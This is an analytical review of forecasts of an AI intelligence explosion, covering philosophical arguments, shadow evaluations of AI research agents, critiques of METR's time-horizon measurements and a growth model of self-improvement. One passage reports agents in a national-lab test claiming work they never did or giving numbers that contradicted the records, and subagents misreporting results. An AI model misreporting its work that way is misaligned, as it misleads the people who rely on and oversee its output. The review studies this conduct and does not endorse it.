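### Thorstad's answers to Chalmers and Bostrom

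Thorstad also argues that the leading philosophical defenses of an intelligence explosion don't overcome these doubts. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who designed a computer although his design ability was only slightly better than that of an average person, who designs nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, so it is poor evidence about what happens after many rounds of improvement. The example also substitutes design ability for intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent but couldn't have designed a computer. And it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything.

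These objections seem right, but they leave the thesis unsupported without refuting it. Eth and Davidson have better evidence than Chalmers did, because they use measurements of software progress over several years. But those years are a small part of the curve, and people did most of the research during them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more detailed argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), based on this equation:

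rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. If the AI supplies optimization power in proportion to its own intelligence, I, and recalcitrance is constant, then intelligence grows at a rate proportional to I, which is exponential growth. Bostrom assumes instead that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so the rate is proportional to I² and growth is hyperbolic. In his worked example, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

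Bostrom appealed to Moore's law to argue that recalcitrance would fall, assuming that chip capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the effort had risen eighteen-fold and that chip capacity isn't intelligence, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

For hardware, that conclusion comes from confusing effort per doubling, which rose, with effort per unit, which is how Bostrom defines recalcitrance. Each doubling adds about as many transistors as all the earlier ones together, so the effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Even with Thorstad's correction, chips that designed chips would have improved faster than exponentially, as long as their design ability kept up with their transistor count. His case against Bostrom depends almost entirely on the assumption that design ability would grow more slowly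 than transistor count.

Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that takes us only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His arguments make it likely that growth will eventually slow, but they don't show whether that happens before or after AI far surpasses human researchers. To show that it happens before, skeptics need evidence about what AI can't do now.

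### Checkable and open-ended work

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) charts people's views by how seriously they take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between what AI can do and what it changes. Many heads of AI companies score high on potential and low on obstacles, while people who mainly want to protect existing professions and institutions score low on potential and high on obstacles. The three researchers score high on both and are founding an organization, STABL, to work from that position. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

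People who hold this view expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think society will change only as fast as people and organizations can adapt. If AI discovers drugs faster, for example, the drugs still have to go through clinical trials. Even during an intelligence explosion, a company's models could improve at an accelerating rate while hospitals took years to adopt them.

Their doubts about the explosion itself have more to do with what they call a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. Companies can train models most intensively on work that a computer can check, so a gap makes sense. One of Naam's examples of easily verified work is the AI-generated proof that resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Open-ended research has no known answer to check against,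 and a researcher has to decide which hypotheses to test, what evidence would settle the question and when to give up. If AI is much worse at this, then time horizons, which are measured mostly on checkable tasks, are a poor guide to when AI can take over AI research.

### The shadow evaluations

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Peter Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. Earlier studies had mostly asked AI agents to improve a fixed score, or had sent AI-written papers to anonymous conference reviewers, whose judgments are very noisy. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues instead took the main research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, gave each to an agent and had the original authors grade the resulting paper. In this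 method, which they call a shadow evaluation, the agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

One question was whether a chatbot's personality can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate, before the correct answers are known. Each agent got $3,000 of credit for calls to the AI model, a separate budget for time on graphics processors, web access and six days. The researchers added the sixth day because both agents had handed in drafts that they themselves rated as weak rejects. The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, running in OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a model use tools and delegate work to subagents.

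The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed in advance had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. Apart from logistics, the researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable rewrite.

The graders rejected both papers. On a scale of 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the alarm paper a 1. The graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to the graders' own early ideas, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak experiments. In the personality project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the alarm project, the agent tried six approaches and dropped them all within fourteen hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no signal inside the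 model would work better than existing methods. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over, and both finished with more than half of their credit unspent. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have been enough to get them rejected without a review.

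To check that OpenClaw wasn't the cause of the problems, the researchers repeated the alarm project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own Codex software. It used more realistic data but made many of the same mistakes. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly.

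### What two rejections can show

Two rejections are very weak evidence about how often agents fail. The collaborators' median prediction was a 30 percent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept, and an agent with that success rate would fail twice in a row about half the time. How the agents failed is more informative, because similar mistakes appeared in all five runs, including two pilots.

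The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses. The graders knew AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Some of the lead researchers were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The bug in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its context each time. No human researcher worked under the same six-day limit, which makes the grades harder to interpret, although the agents left time and money unused, so they probably didn't fail for lack of either. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a Nature news report, some experts think tighter software around the model would fix part of the problem. After the pilots, Kirgis and colleagues had asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve that software, but its changes didn't address the main failures.

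A bigger uncertainty is whether AI progress needs this kind of research at all. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of it does and how much comes from steadily improving well-defined scores. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, on the blog AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that companies already use agents productively to make AI systems more efficient, because efficiency is easy to measure. They don't think gains on such narrow tasks will lead to explosive progress, but they give little argument for this. Their concession about efficiency is a large one, because more efficient software lets a company run more agents on the same chips, whether or not those agents can write a good conference paper. If the extra agents find further efficiency gains, something like Eth and Davidson's loop could run for as long as measurable improvements remained.

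Kapoor and Narayanan have a better argument, which is Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applied to research. Even if AI made the parts it can do a hundred times faster, they write, the overall speedup would still be small. Its size depends on how much of the work AI can do. Research would go about twice as fast if AI could do half the work, nine times as fast if it could do 90 percent, and fifty times as fast if it could do 99 percent. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that it had seen no significant speedup even though AI wrote most of its production code, which fits the low end of that range.

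### Tests of newer models

Opus 4.8 is no longer among the best models. In November, Kapoor and colleagues were still planning to repeat the shadow evaluations with improved models, but other tests have covered some of the same questions.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its staff's work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings, much like the agents in the shadow evaluations. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to tell when to start again.

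Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent in Epoch's test and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's capability index. Someone who extrapolates the index would treat them as about equally close to doing Epoch's work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* similarly describes Astra as solving extremely hard problems but struggling to work out what the user wanted. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch's David Owen (2026) answers no, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

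*Into the Unknown* (Sean Welleck, 2026) describes a larger test in other sciences. Researchers at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for following up their own work, along with conditions that a good paper would have to meet. Nine leading agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. That is a strict standard, but 114 of the papers also failed an integrity check, most often because the agents claimed work they had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the records.

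The researchers found no fabrication in the final papers from the shadow evaluations. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught every case. Some failures in open-ended research may therefore be fairly easy to fix, even if poor judgment about what to try next isn't.

Performance on open-ended work is also improving. In the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety describes in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents attempt real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether the work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects when the index came out. Opus 4.8 later reached 8.3 percent and Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent, partly because of better supporting software. Opus 4.8,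 which failed the shadow evaluations, was therefore already about half as successful as Fable 5, a stronger model from the same company. Checkable work may still be improving faster than open-ended work, in which case the gap between them is growing, but two shadow evaluations from a single summer can't show a trend.

Reports on Fable 5.2 are less systematic. The model solved two open problems in theoretical physics, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Ethan Mollick gave it a series of open-ended challenges for One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He calls it "almost" AGI but still finds that it falls well behind people on parts of many tasks.

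### Speeding up research without replacing researchers

Agents can speed up research even if they keep failing when they work alone. A researcher can choose the hypotheses and decide when to abandon them, supplying the judgment that the agents in the shadow evaluations lacked, while the agents do the engineering.

OpenAI's researchers increasingly work this way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of agents working on their own rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) repeats the company's caveat that some of the increase may reflect changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate.

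The breakdown by task doesn't fit neatly with the idea that AI is good at whatever is easy to check. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the work of writing the code that runs finished models. Developers can usually measure whether such code works and how fast it is, so something other than difficulty of checking must make it hard to write.

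People still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI staff who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea when the company asked them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another said that an idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff who worked on later training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. Infobae also reports that some researchers complained that agents lacked "research taste", while one had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. These are the recollections of a few employees at the company that makes Codex, so they are weak evidence of a trend.

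Someone who expects fast progress without a runaway can accept all of this as long as people keep a steady share of the work and remain the slow part of the process. Outsiders may struggle to tell how quickly that share is falling, because the models they can test are not always the ones companies use internally. Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, and Kirgis and colleagues could not test the company's strongest model.

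## The case that the trend lines cannot carry the forecast

People who expect an intelligence explosion extend the trend lines, and people who doubt it mostly argue that open-ended research doesn't follow those trends. A third group thinks the charts can't support a forecast in either direction. They generally accept that AI is improving fast, but they doubt that anyone can tell from a chart whether the improvement is steady, speeding up or about to stop.

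### Units of unequal size

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units. A thermometer has equal units because going from 10 to 11 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 30 to 31. On a scale without them, a higher number still means a better model, but the size of a gap between two scores has no definite meaning. Claims about the speed of progress then have no definite meaning either, since speed is the size of a gap divided by the time it took.

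Suppose a company releases a model every six months, each with twice the time horizon of the last. The right-hand column below shows how often each model would succeed at tasks that take a person an hour, according to METR's formula. The calculation uses a β of 1, the value that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 and 80 percent horizons imply.

| Model | Time horizon | Doublings since model A | Success on one-hour tasks |
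|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 minutes | 0 | 20% |
| B | 30 minutes | 1 | 33% |
| C | 1 hour | 2 | 50% |
| D | 2 hours | 3 | 67% |
| E | 4 hours | 4 | 80% |
| F | 8 hours | 5 | 89% |

Every column ranks the models in the same order. Progress is accelerating when measured in hours, because each gain is twice as large as the one before, but it is steady when measured in doublings. The gains on the one-hour tasks shrink from 17 percentage points to 9, so someone who follows only that benchmark might conclude that AI progress is stalling.

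The choice of scale also affects the extrapolation. If the horizon keeps doubling at the same rate, model F's successors will reach 167 hours, one work-month, in a little over two years. If it instead keeps growing by 4 hours every six months, the latest gain, they will take about 20 years. Forecasters aren't entirely free to choose between the two, though, because constant growth of 4 hours fits the earlier models badly.

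Lewis accepts that the exponential growth of time horizons is a real finding, since METR timed people separately and nothing forced the result to be a straight line on a logarithmic chart. But Lewis suspects the finding is mostly about people, because the time someone needs for a task seems to rise exponentially as the task gets harder for them. A mathematics question from a doctoral exam might take a student an hour and most other people weeks with the textbooks. If so, a pupil who improved steadily at mathematics would also have an exponentially growing time horizon. METR's raw results fit this explanation. The share of its tasks that the best models complete rose roughly in a straight line until about 2024 and in a steeper straight line afterward. Each doubling of the horizon corresponded to an increase of about 6 percentage points in that share.

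Treating hours as units of capability also has strange consequences. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719, so by this measure a single update was a bigger advance than all progress from the invention of the computer to Opus 4.5. Lewis admits that this comparison may be unfair, because both estimates are very uncertain and the step is much smaller at 80 percent reliability. But the latest doubling on any steady exponential adds as much as all earlier progress combined.

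Capability indexes have a similar problem. Epoch's index assumes the same S-shaped curve for every benchmark, and the size of its unit depends on that assumption. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at both ends fit the scores about as well. Lewis thinks swapping one shape for another changes only details. Letting each benchmark have its own curve is more damaging, because the scores then determine only the order of the models.

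Lewis seems right that "AI capability is growing exponentially" has no definite meaning, but this weakens forecasts less than it might seem to. The AI Futures Project needs to know when the time horizon will pass a threshold, and that date doesn't depend on whether each hour of horizon represents the same amount of capability. Lewis replies that the forecast then depends entirely on the threshold. A forecaster can extrapolate a metric without saying what it means until it reaches the threshold, but then has to say what reaching it means, and that claim is premise 3, which already had the weakest evidence.

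### The bend in 2024

Time horizons and Epoch's index both began rising faster in 2024, around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Lewis suggests that the two measures may agree because they share a flaw, rather than because progress really sped up.

Benchmarks differ in how sharply scores rise with ability, which statisticians call discrimination. If newer tests discriminate more sharply than older ones, a steady improvement in ability will look like a speedup as models move from the old tests to the new. METR's suite combines very short tasks, many of them single actions, with longer tasks that have many steps. If a longer task has ten steps that all have to go right, raising the success rate on each step from 90 to 95 percent raises the success rate on the whole task from 35 to 60 percent. The short tasks make up roughly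 the easiest quarter of the suite, and scores started rising faster at about the point where models had finished that quarter.

On Epoch's index, benchmarks released from 2024 onward discriminate between models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. Many of the newer ones test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, skills reasoning models are good at. WeirdML, a single benchmark with lower discrimination, showed no acceleration.

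Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. Epoch's method estimates each benchmark's discrimination and adjusts for it, so the speedup in the index may be real. But the two measures are not independent, so the two bends together are weaker evidence than they would be if they were.

### An S-curve through the same points

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) accepts METR's time horizons but disputes the exponential curve METR fitted to them. The paper fits an S-curve to the horizons of 15 models that were among the best when they came out, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The S-curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was June 6, 2025, about eight months before the paper was published. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

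That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizon itself, while METR fits its logarithm. On their measure, missing a three-hour horizon by 20 minutes counts a hundred times as much as missing GPT-4's four-minute horizon by 2 minutes, although the second error is far larger in proportion. An S-curve can therefore score better by closely matching the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and say they want to show that exponential forecasts are fragile rather than offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

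They also propose an explanation for why growth has looked exponential. Their model separates the abilities of the underlying language model from what reasoning adds:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here h is the time horizon and d is the release date. The function b describes the base model, which improves with more data and greater size. The function r describes reasoning and is zero for models that don't use it. Each follows its own S-curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Because the two parts multiply, total growth can continue if reasoning starts improving quickly as the base model levels off. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing fast until the last one passes its inflection point, then flattens. Their fit puts the base model's inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning's in June 2026.

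We can check both curves against newer models. An S-curve of this type is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. Around June 2025, the best horizons were 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), so the single S-curve implies a ceiling of about three to four hours. METR had already put Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025, seven weeks before the paper came out. It later put Opus 4.6 at 12 hours and Claude Mythos Preview at 16 or more. These later estimates are very uncertain, but the lowest plausible values were 5 hours for Opus 4.6 (Timothy B. Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*) and 8.5 hours for Mythos (The Decoder, *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*). Both are above the ceiling, so the single S-curve was wrong.

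The two-part model is harder to test. Its forecast stays close to METR's long-run exponential until July 2026, when that trend reaches roughly five hours, and then falls behind. By then reasoning would be at about half its maximum and the base model would have little left to add, so the overall ceiling should be around ten hours. METR's best estimate for Mythos is well above that, but the low end of its range isn't. METR stopped adding models to the original chart in May 2026, just before the two forecasts diverge. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update shows continued exponential growth on checkable work, which counts against a plateau.

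The general idea behind the two-part model still holds. If a long exponential is a series of S-curves, its past regularity can't show that another S-curve will follow. Kwa cites the same succession of training methods as a reason to expect more. Which view is right depends on how many such methods remain to be found, and we can't infer that from time horizons.

Another reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Jonas Moss, 2026), reached the more defensible conclusion that four curve shapes fit METR's data about equally well.

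| Shape of growth in the time horizon | Reaches one month | Reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Faster than exponential (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Flexible (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Leveling off at a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

The first three shapes give dates within a year of each other for reaching the work-month horizon, but their dates for much longer horizons differ by more. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the data barely changed the date implied by Moss's starting assumptions. Kwa objected that METR's data go back to 2019 and that some of these shapes wouldn't fit the older models. Moss then added those models, and the four shapes still fit about equally well. The data did count against slower-than-exponential growth, since the flexible curve could have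 shown it and didn't.

METR rejects S-curves because it has seen no slowdown. Until one appears, METR notes, tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate, including the one from Ge and colleagues, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

### Hours as a measure of difficulty

METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs to complete it. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis objected to using human time this way in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025). In October 2026, the statisticians Drew Nguyen and Fithian checked the assumption and proposed two alternatives to METR's method.

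Nguyen and Fithian's Model 1 replaces the straight line with a flexible curve that can only rise and is the same for every AI. Model 2 also gives each task its own difficulty, so two one-hour tasks can differ in difficulty, and lets related tasks be hard or easy together. It also allows for an AI's tendency to get the same result when it repeats a task. In METR's data, 83 percent of sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 percent expected if the attempts were independent. To compare the models, Nguyen and Fithian held back groups of related tasks, fitted each model to the rest and predicted the results on the missing ones. Both models predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures they used.

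The effect on the trend is modest. The new horizons differ most from METR's for models from roughly the GPT-4 era, which have horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of these new estimates fall outside METR's original 95 percent intervals. For AI, 30-minute tasks are barely harder than 2-minute tasks, so a tenfold jump in the horizon within that range reflects a smaller gain in ability than a jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours. All the methods give nearly the same horizons for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth, and the method couldn't have produced it automatically because it doesn't use release dates.

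Model 2 also gives each AI an ability score based on its odds of success, separate from its time horizon. Oddly, after rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Model 2's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore track ability at its tasks better than it tracks hours. This fits Lewis's account quite well, because the ability scores rise roughly in a straight line and the growth becomes exponential only when they are converted to hours.

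Marcus and Davis's objection is therefore only partly right. Across METR's software tasks as a whole, the time a task takes humans is a good predictor of how difficult it is for AI. It can be a much worse predictor outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work that found only a weak relationship for understanding videos and for a broad range of economically useful tasks.

Their analysis matters more for the future than for the past. METR's tasks stop at about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. Suppose AI ability keeps improving at the pace that has recently doubled the horizon every 4.3 months. If difficulty also rises as before, getting from Mythos's 16 hours to a work-month takes 15 months. With the same improvement in AI, it takes 7 months if difficulty rises half as steeply with each doubling of task length, and 29 months if it rises twice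 as steeply.

### Too few long tasks

METR's original chart stops being reliable at 16 hours because METR can find a model's limits only with tasks that the model fails, and it has few that are hard enough. It also has little information about how long the hardest tasks take. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, wrote in reply to Moss that people had timed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks, and researchers had guessed how long the rest take.

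In a March 2026 note for METR, Barry estimated that most of these guesses are within a factor of four of the true time. Errors that large probably push the top of the range upward, because the tasks listed as longest will include many overestimates. Barry also recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 in several ways.

| Calculation | Horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
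| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leaving out tasks that METR has made public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leaving out public tasks and correcting for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second row is the strangest, because crediting the model with extra successes lowers its score. Opus 4.6 fails a few very easy tasks, and these failures make the fitted curve slope gently, so it falls to 50 percent only at a longer task length. When those failures are counted as successes, the curve is steeper and crosses 50 percent at a shorter task length. Lewis thinks this happens because METR's short and long tasks differ in how sharply they separate stronger models from weaker ones, so one curve can't fit both.

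Leaving out the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's estimated horizon mainly because the model did very well on a handful of AI research problems among them. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those problems, and Barry suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Barry also warns against drawing strong conclusions from the correction for errors in task lengths. In simulations, adding a similar amount of error sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

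METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which covers all of these figures. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate from about 14 and a half hours to 8 or 20. The interval spans 3.7 doublings, or 16 months of progress at the faster pace. For Mythos, The Decoder gives a range of 8.5 to 55 hours, which is nearly a year of progress. Someone who starts from one recent model and counts doublings should add at least that much uncertainty to the date. Fitting a line through many models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the models all attempt the same few long tasks.

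Longer tasks are expensive because METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. A single human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee expects many experienced programmers would have to quit their jobs to try one. METR added much longer tasks in November, but Kinniment and colleagues still say the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus points out that the tasks run out only at 50 percent success, and that METR could learn more by requiring 80 or 95 percent. That would help somewhat, but METR's formula has only two parameters, so the 80 percent horizon isn't a separate measurement, and failures on easy tasks also distort it. In a January 2026 note on limitations (METR 2026), Kwa estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none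 of them faulty, whereas METR's whole suite has about 230 tasks.

A deeper problem, which Kwa's note raises, is that a horizon of months or years has no clear meaning. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most jobs that take people months involve working with others. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. Kwa writes that there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks that involve going back and forth with a person. The AI 2027 forecast used thresholds of this length, so it extrapolated to a point on the scale that nobody had defined.

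### How far the slope can be trusted

METR's main defense is that the trend matters more than any one point on it. Kwa does not claim to know Opus 4.5's horizon precisely, and says it could be 3.5 hours or 6.5. He still stands by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the extrapolation that AI will reach a one-month horizon around 2030.

The arithmetic supports him. METR's tasks span roughly a factor of 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings. If the longest ones take half as long as METR thinks, the true growth across that range is 12 doublings instead of 13, and the doubling time changes by about 8 percent. Errors that affect every task by the same factor don't change it at all. Nathan Witkin objects in Transformer that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, but if those people were slower than typical engineers by a constant factor, the doubling time would be the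 same. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent but barely affects the doubling time.

The defense is much weaker over short periods. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, both released in 2025, the horizon grew about fivefold, or 2.3 doublings. An error of one doubling in Opus 4.5's horizon would account for over 40 percent of that growth. Kwa acknowledges that if METR has systematically misjudged the length of its longer tasks, it may also have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025. The evidence for the long-run slope is good, but most forecasts of early dates use the recent slope.

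Other benchmarks also support the long-run trend. METR found similar exponential growth in horizons outside software. Horizons in mathematics were about as long as in software, but those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. These benchmarks aren't fully independent, since their developers usually choose tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. Still, growth on so many of them would be hard to explain if models weren't getting much better.

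Similar slopes don't imply similar dates, however. A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind, which at seven months each is a delay of three to four years. Forecasting when AI research will be automated requires knowing where research falls in this range. The slope may also differ in practice. Naam reports that the length of task AI could complete inside OpenAI, at 80 percent success, grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. Four months at one company is little evidence, but it comes from actual research work.

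### Rankings, hours and equal units

Lewis's objection applies to some conclusions people draw from the charts more than to others. Many useful claims need only a reliable ranking, and some have a natural unit.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is better at METR's tasks than Opus 4.5 | A ranking |
| AI will be able to do a particular research job by 2028 | A ranking against a fixed standard |
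| The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was larger than the step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | A ranking of gaps |
| The length of the METR tasks that AI can do doubles every seven months | Accurate human times |
| AI capability is growing exponentially, or is hitting a wall | Equal units of capability |
| Capability is improving twice as fast as last year | Equal units of capability |

Lewis thinks people can rank gaps when the difference is obvious. People don't need an exact scale of democracy to see that the United States is further from North Korea than from Iceland, but finer comparisons quickly become arbitrary.

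The claim that an intelligence explosion is coming and the claim that progress is fast but steady both need a scale with equal units. Testing either claim means choosing a metric and accepting that the result applies only to that metric. A forecast that AI will replace a company's programmers by a certain date doesn't have this problem.

Comparing times avoids part of the difficulty. If a company reaches some level of performance in six months and would have needed twelve without AI's help, then AI has doubled its pace on any scale that ranks models correctly. But nobody can observe how long the company would have taken without AI, and estimating that time usually means extrapolating an earlier trend, which requires choosing a scale again.

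Computing power is a more useful measure because it has a true zero and equal units. If new software matches an older model's performance with a tenth of the computing power, it is ten times as efficient, however capability is defined. As Lewis points out, that doesn't make a model ten times as capable when it uses the original amount of computing power. But Eth and Davidson's feedback loop depends on how fast AI software improves, which researchers can measure as efficiency. Lewis's objection mainly affects the next step in their argument, where more efficient software has to produce more research.

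## When a self-improvement loop speeds up and when it fades

Eth and Davidson think automated AI research could keep accelerating, while Naam expects diminishing returns to hold it back. All three accept that the feedback loop exists and that improvements get harder to find. They disagree about which effect is stronger, which a short equation can state precisely.

### The growth equation

Let A be the level of AI software, measured as efficiency, so that when A doubles, the same chips do twice as much AI work. Let R be research effort, the amount of research going on at a given time. Economists often model innovation like this:

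growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

The growth rate is the proportional increase in A per year, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ determines how much extra effort raises the growth rate. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the growth rate. Economists usually assume λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β determines how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better. If β is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate once software is twice as good.

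While people do the research, R depends on hiring. If AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips, R is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many automated researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^λ · A^(−β) = A^(λ−β). As software improves, this rate rises if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal and falls if λ is smaller. Chan and colleagues call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research effort, so progress accelerates if r is above 1.

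Suppose the first doubling of A takes six months.

| λ − β | Second doubling | Eleventh doubling | Total for the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (r above 1) | 5.2 months | 1.5 months | 35 months |
| 0 (r equal to 1) | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| −0.2 (r below 1) | 6.9 months | 24 months | 121 months |

In the top row, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 46 months, or 7.7 times the length of the first. This is hyperbolic growth. In the bottom row, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before.

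A loop that fades can still produce large gains. Suppose full automation makes software improve ten times as fast overnight, so that the first doubling takes 0.6 months, and λ − β is −0.2. Progress starts slowing immediately but takes three years to fall back to its old pace. By then software is 100,000 times as efficient, if that much improvement is possible.

Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the gap between λ and β. Chan and colleagues work through an example using Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three subfields of AI research, from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.4 and each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half. The equation reaches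 infinity less than two months later.

The λ estimate of 1.40 is suspicious because it implies that doubling the workforce makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be just under 1 and progress would slow slightly. That is probably too pessimistic, since historical data constrain the ratio of the exponents better than they constrain either one. Keeping r at 1.4 and lowering λ to 1 delays the tenfold speedup to almost two years. But r is uncertain too. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, and two of their three 90 percent intervals include values below 1. The widest interval runs from 0.38 to 2.7.

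### Work that AI can't speed up

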